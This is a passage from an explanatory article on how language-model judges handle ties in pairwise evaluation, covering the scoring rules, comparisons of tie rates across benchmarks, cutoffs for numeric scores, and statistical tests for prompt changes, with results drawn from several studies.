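The size of the effect also depends on the material. Zhao and colleagues made 50 more pairs from FinQA, a set of financial calculations, in which the weaker answer skips a step, such as finding the number to divide by. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude chose the fuller answer in 94% of comparisons on the FinQA pairs, up from 71.5% on the HotpotQA pairs. DeepSeek chose it less often on FinQA (46%) than on HotpotQA (79%).

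They also tested whether the exact wording mattered, using Claude and the FinQA pairs. A faithful rewording of the correctness-first prompt produced no ties and 91% correct picks. A version that explicitly required a tie whenever the final answers matched produced 100% ties. The tie rate therefore depended on whether the prompt let more complete reasoning break a tie. But Claude had shown little loss on FinQA, so this test doesn't establish whether its 28.5% tie rate on HotpotQA would hold under a similar rewording.

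Another limitation is that the researchers built the pairs partly from templates. They acknowledge that surface patterns might reveal which answer they had altered. If they do, the near-perfect results with the plain prompt could overstate how well these judges would notice a missing step in ordinary text.

### Removing the citations before judging

If an instruction to ignore citations makes the judge ignore evidence too, the evaluator can instead remove the citations before the comparison. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-step procedure for this called TRACE. In the first step, the model turns both answers into records with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty, leaving out source titles and citation marks. In the second step, the model sees only these records and compares them.

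On the HotpotQA moderate-gap pairs, the five judges chose the fuller answer 96.5–100% of the time and tied on the rest. On the equal-content pairs, the three commercial judges tied every time. The procedure therefore removed the preference for citations without hiding the missing step from the judges. An earlier version that recorded only what mattered for correctness could leave out that step as well, so the result depends on what the procedure records.

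The two-step procedure used about four times as many tokens as a single judgment and cost 5.3–5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per thousand comparisons with GPT-5.5. The extra cost isn't always worthwhile. GPT-5.5 already chose the fuller answer in 99% of the moderate-gap comparisons with the single-step correctness-first prompt. In a separate test, the same prompt gave 398 ties when GPT-5.5 made 400 comparisons of complete answers with and without citation display. The second step helped Claude much more, raising the share of moderate-gap pairs in which it chose the fuller answer from 71.5% to 100%.

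Zhao and colleagues warn that the model may already do some of the judging in the first step. The record has a field for missing support, and missing support is what makes the weaker answer worse. For the question about the Black Seminoles, the model might write that the link to the Mascogos is missing, which leaves little to decide in the second step. We can't tell from the high success rate how much each step contributed, or how well the procedure would handle a flaw that has no field.

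A tie rate of zero is not necessarily ideal on these pairs either. Claude's score of 100% comes from counting the fuller answer as correct on all 100 pairs, including the nine that both annotators called ties. A judge that matched the annotators exactly would have picked the fuller answer on 91 pairs and tied on nine.

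## Scoring ties and comparing tie rates across judges and benchmarks

An evaluator ranking judges by accuracy has to decide how to score ties. On known-gap pairs, evaluators commonly count a tie as an error, give it half credit, or exclude it from the score.

### How the rule decides the ranking

The table applies all three rules to the judges of search passages in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, using the 2019 queries.

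| Judge | Tie rate | Ties as errors | Half credit | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 57.6% (1st) | 73.6% (2nd) | 84.7% (4th) |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 56.5% (2nd) | 74.3% (1st) | 87.8% (3rd) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 50.6% (3rd) | 73.3% (3rd) | 92.7% (1st) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 50.4% (4th) | 72.2% (4th) | 89.5% (2nd) |

Llama ranks first if the evaluator counts ties as errors and last if the evaluator drops them. Giving ties half credit puts all four judges within about two points of each other. The verdicts are the same in every column, so the ranking changes only because of the scoring rule.

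If a tie earns credit k, between 0 and 1, a judge's score is its correct-win rate plus k times its tie rate. Llama and Qwen score equally when k is 0.52. Llama scores higher below that value, and Qwen scores higher above it.

The right credit depends on what happens after a tie. If the evaluator picks an answer at random, it will be right on half of the tied pairs, so k should be 0.5. If a person checks tied pairs and is nearly always right, a tie is worth more than 0.5, minus the cost of the person's time. A tie is worth nothing if the task requires a winner and nobody will look at the pair again.

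Dropping ties gives the same score as assuming that the judge would have been right on its tied pairs as often as it was on the others. Qwen, for example, effectively gets credit for 92.7% of the pairs on which it contradicted itself. This is too generous, because tied pairs tend to be harder. In the extreme case, a judge that names a winner in only one of a hundred pairs, and gets it right, scores 100%.

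The same choice comes up when researchers use a judge to rank chatbots. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, counts a tie as half a win for each model. In the earlier example of ten questions, chatbot X scores 65% under this rule and 71% if ties are dropped. When two chatbots are compared directly, both rules always put the same one ahead. When several chatbots face the same opponent, the two rules can rank them differently. A chatbot with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties scores 60% with half-wins and 67% without ties, while one with 62 wins and 38 losses scores 62% either way.

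*Before the Action* (2026) uses a finer scale. An answer gets 1 if the judge finds it significantly better, 0.75 if slightly better, and 0.5 for a tie. The paper then averages the scores from the two orders. An answer judged significantly better in one order and slightly worse in the other gets 0.625, where the swap rule would record a tie.

When an evaluator must pick one winner from many candidates, the rule for breaking ties can matter more than the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into HTML and revised each result seven times. A judge scored all eight versions from 0 to 100 and often gave several the same score. On 476 financial tables, picking the earliest of the top-scoring versions was significantly better than picking from all eight at random. Picking the latest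 was significantly worse than that random baseline, and breaking ties at random was not clearly different from it.

The judge's scores were identical in all three cases. The revisions had made the tables worse on average, so a rule that favoured early versions helped regardless of how the judge scored them.

### Why tie rates from different benchmarks don't compare

Even under the same scoring rule, a judge's tie rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it would compare with a judge tested on another, partly because benchmarks contain different shares of equal pairs. Suppose judge S ties on 20% of pairs with a known quality gap and 70% of equal pairs, while judge T ties on 35% and 50%. S is better on both kinds. But if equal pairs make up half of S's benchmark and only a tenth of T's, S's overall tie rate is 45% and T's is 36.5%, so T wrongly looks more discerning.

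A judge's overall reversal rate also depends on how far apart the paired items are in quality. Brocai and Becker also tested their judges on 200 student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6. GPT-5.4-mini reversed its verdict on 38% of pairs with equal grades, 27% of pairs one grade apart and 16% of pairs further apart. These groups made up 28%, 45% and 27% of the pairs, which gives an overall rate of 27%. If the shares were instead 10%, 30% and 60%, the overall rate would be about 21%.

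An evaluator who knows the grade gap between the responses in each pair can partly correct for this by calculating a tie rate for each group of pairs with the same gap, then weighting the groups identically for every judge. This works only if a one-grade gap means much the same in both sets, which is doubtful when one contains essays and the other computer code.

How often a judge agrees with experts depends partly on which systems wrote the answers. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared an automatic judge with experts on long research reports, counting a tie as a verdict. The judge agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs from a strong and a weak system, but on 43.4% of pairs from two of the best systems. The experts' agreement with each other also fell, from 73.1% to 55.3%.

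Some benchmarks compare every model with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor, because comparing every pair takes many more judgments. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the anchor on the 750 requests of Arena-Hard-v2.0. The strongest model, o3, beat all the others on about 500 requests. If two models lose to o3 by the same verdict, the verdicts don't show which is better, so the two are in effect tied.

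On average, two models got the same verdict 55% of the time with o3 as the anchor and 39% of the time with the mid-ranked o3 Mini. The judge probably also declares more ties when the anchor is mid-ranked, because the anchor is then closer in quality to many of the models. If so, a benchmark could have more ties in its raw verdicts and still rank models better.

The ties being compared must also be of the same kind, because a judge may tie far more often when it scores answers separately than when it compares them, as GPT-5 did in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. Tie rates also depend on smaller decisions about what to count. *LaoBench* asks the judge again if its output is unreadable, and records a tie if the second attempt also fails. Kim leaves out pairs of identical outputs, which would have raised the tie rate without showing anything about the judge. Even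 with those pairs removed, the same judge tied on 37.5% of pairs in one dataset and 49.1% in the other.

When the judge returns numerical scores, the evaluator often treats differences below a cutoff as ties, so the cutoff sets the tie rate. *SVGFaith* (2026) tests automatic scores for how faithfully a drawing matches its description. Raising the cutoff from 0 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 increased one score's tie rate from 0% to 21.3%. Its accuracy fell from 89.8% to 74.8% because some correct wins became ties. Wrong wins also fell, from 10.2% to 3.9%, and decisive accuracy, which excludes ties, rose to 95%. The same cutoff produces many more ties for a score whose values all lie within a few hundredths of each other.

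Judges with similar tie rates can still differ widely in how often they choose one system's replies over another's. Han, Cho and Bak (2026), in *MindTailor*, had three judges compare replies to people in emotional distress, with three runs in each order. No judge's tie rate exceeded 0.4% in any set of comparisons. In one set, GPT-4o-mini chose the new method's replies over those of a simple prompt 62% of the time, while GLM-4.5-Air chose them 86% of the time.

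### Tie rates and telling systems apart

An evaluator who wants to rank systems needs to know how many pairs of systems the benchmark can separate. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, reports this number alongside the tie rate. The study evaluates AI agents rather than language model judges, but ties cause the same problem there. If agents are scored only on whether they completed a task, two agents tie whenever both succeed or both fail. Diaz treats a high tie rate as a sign that a measure has limited resolution.

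The alternative measure also takes into account partial progress and speed. It is based on which agent was first to reach each level of progress on a task. Diaz then averaged the results over all tasks for each pair of agents and tested whether the difference was statistically significant, correcting for the large number of tests. The table gives each measure's tie rate and the share of agent pairs it separated.

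| Benchmark | Ties, success only | Pairs separated, success only | Ties, progress and speed | Pairs separated, progress and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds (SGRL) | 56.1% | 75.5% | 44.6% | 79.7% |
| OpenHands-Index | 74.6% | 55.6% | 36.8% | 78.0% |
| AgentBoard | 78.9% | 59.1% | 34.9% | 72.0% |
| The Agent Company | 80.9% | 74.2% | 34.8% | 81.7% |
| Text adventures (TALES) | 84.1% | 28.0% | 23.0% | 80.4% |

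Within each benchmark, the measure with fewer ties separated more pairs of agents, but this relationship is much weaker between benchmarks. When only success was counted, The Agent Company had more ties than OpenHands-Index but separated many more pairs. The number of tasks and the real differences between the agents also affect how many pairs a benchmark can separate.

Adding a random number to every score would remove ties, so Diaz also compared two runs of the same model as if they came from different models. None of the measures found a significant difference. The tie rate alone isn't enough to judge a measure. On the text adventures, a related measure, which compares how quickly agents move from one level to the next, had almost the same tie rate as the measure in the table (23.2%) but separated only 58.7% of pairs.

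Part of the gain comes from measuring something new. Two agents that both finish a task are tied if only success matters, and breaking that tie by speed helps only an evaluator who cares about speed.

Ties also increase the number of comparisons an evaluator needs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that a one-sided test needs 617 comparisons that distinguish the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 advantage. Allowing for ties, an evaluator would need 1,012 requests with o3 Mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than the 750 in Arena-Hard-v2.0.

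A judge with a very high tie rate can still rank items fairly well if it makes enough comparisons. Gemma-3-4B reversed its verdict on 78% of Brocai and Becker's pairs of school texts, and GPT-5.4-nano on only 22%. Yet the rankings built from their verdicts correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Each text appeared in many pairs, so Gemma's correct verdicts on texts that differed widely in quality were enough to put most texts in roughly the right place.

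Across six judges and two collections of texts, how well a judge ranked the texts correlated strongly with its consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs (0.90), but only weakly with its consistency on the closest quarter (0.25). The second figure is very uncertain because there were only twelve data points, but the difference suggests that an evaluator who wants a ranking should worry more about ties on pairs that are far apart.

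### Matching the human tie rate

When human raters can call ties but the judge returns scores, the evaluator needs a cutoff below which a score difference counts as a tie. Hwang and colleagues set the cutoff so that the judge tied as often as the experts did. If the experts tied on 30% of pairs, for example, the evaluator would raise the cutoff until 30% of the judge's score differences fell below it.

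This helps when comparing several judges, because they all end up with the same tie rate and none can look more accurate merely by declaring more ties. It also means that the tie rate is no longer evidence about the judge.

The method assumes that people call ties at the right rate. Their ties may reflect caution, tiredness or a lack of expertise, and the judge's threshold would then have little to do with quality. The method also matches only the number of ties, not which pairs are tied. If the experts and the judge each call ties on 30% of pairs independently, they will both call a tie on only about 9% of pairs.

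Hwang and colleagues' experts often disagreed about ties. They gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs that only one of two experts called a tie. But half credit on every remaining pair would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%, so the 82.9% must come from a more lenient rule or a different calculation.

An older method, from *Ties Matter* (2023), searches for the cutoff that best agrees with human verdicts, including ties. It takes into account which pairs people tied, but it can fail when people tied nearly all of them. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024), human ratings tied on 55.7% of pairs on average, and on some tasks every pair was a tie. The best cutoff for such a task could be as wide as the whole scale, which would agree perfectly with the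 human ratings by calling every pair a tie. The researchers avoided this by using one cutoff per automatic score for all tasks. With either method, it's safer to choose the cutoff on one set of pairs and test it on another.

### Testing a change of prompt

Many of these problems disappear when an evaluator compares two prompts for the same judge, because the pairs can stay the same. The evaluator still needs a set of known-gap pairs and a separate set of equal pairs, as in the citation study described earlier. With only known-gap pairs, a prompt that forbids ties may look like an improvement with no downside. Ideally, the known-gap pairs include both small and large gaps.

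The evaluator should show the judge every pair in both orders under both prompts, keep the model version and settings the same, and save every verdict. It also helps to run the old prompt twice, because results can change between identical runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, changed its set of top three models on roughly half of identical re-runs, though the exact share depended on how the researchers broke ties for third place. If a new prompt changes no more verdicts than a repeat of the old one, there is little reason to attribute the changes to the new wording.

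The evaluator should report correct wins, ties and wrong wins for pairs with a known gap, and ties and wins for each side for equal pairs. The evaluator must also state whether the rates count verdicts or pairs. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Claude's tie rate is 28.5% when counted by verdict, but 42% when counted by pair if a tie in at least one order makes the pair a tie.

A tie rate from a modest number of pairs is imprecise. If a judge ties on 20% of 200 pairs, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, treating the results as 400 independent verdicts would understate the error, because verdicts on the same pair are related. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole pairs when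 they estimate the uncertainty of a difference.

The simple formula also fails near 0% and 100%. For a judge that never ties on 200 pairs, it gives an error of zero, which can't be right. The Wilson interval, which Zhao and colleagues use for such cases, allows for a true tie rate of up to 1.9%.

Suppose the tie rate on 200 known-gap pairs falls from 20% with the old prompt to 14% with the new one. If these rates came from two different sets of pairs, the 6-point difference would have a standard error of 3.7 points, and chance could easily explain it. With the same pairs, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that tied with one prompt but not the other. If 16 pairs tied only with the old prompt and 4 only with the new one, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.2% of the time. An evaluator who tries several prompts should also correct for the number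 of tests, as Brocai and Becker do when they compare judges.

The drop in ties doesn't show whether the new prompt is better. The next table gives invented results for this example.

| Result on 200 known-gap pairs | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct wins | 140 (70%) | 147 (73.5%) |
| Ties | 40 (20%) | 28 (14%) |
| Wrong wins | 20 (10%) | 25 (12.5%) |
| Accuracy with half credit | 80% | 80.5% |
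| Accuracy with ties dropped | 87.5% | 85.5% |

With the new prompt, the judge gives twelve fewer ties, seven more correct wins and five more wrong ones, so the extra wins are hardly more accurate than coin tosses. The earlier formulas give a resolution of 0.90 with the old prompt and 0.89 with the new one, while the threshold falls from 0.38 to 0.26. If ties on 100 equal pairs also fell from 75 to 60, the new prompt would mostly have made the judge more likely to name a winner.

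A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that the prompts are equivalent. Suppose the tie rates were again 20% and 14%, but 36 pairs tied only with the old prompt and 24 only with the new one. McNemar's test would no longer find a significant difference, because so many pairs changed in both directions. As a rule of thumb, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* divides 2.63 by the square of the split's distance from even to get the number of changed pairs needed for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A 60–40 split is 0.1 from even, so the evaluator would need about 263 changed pairs. If 30% of pairs change, that requires a test set of nearly 900 pairs.
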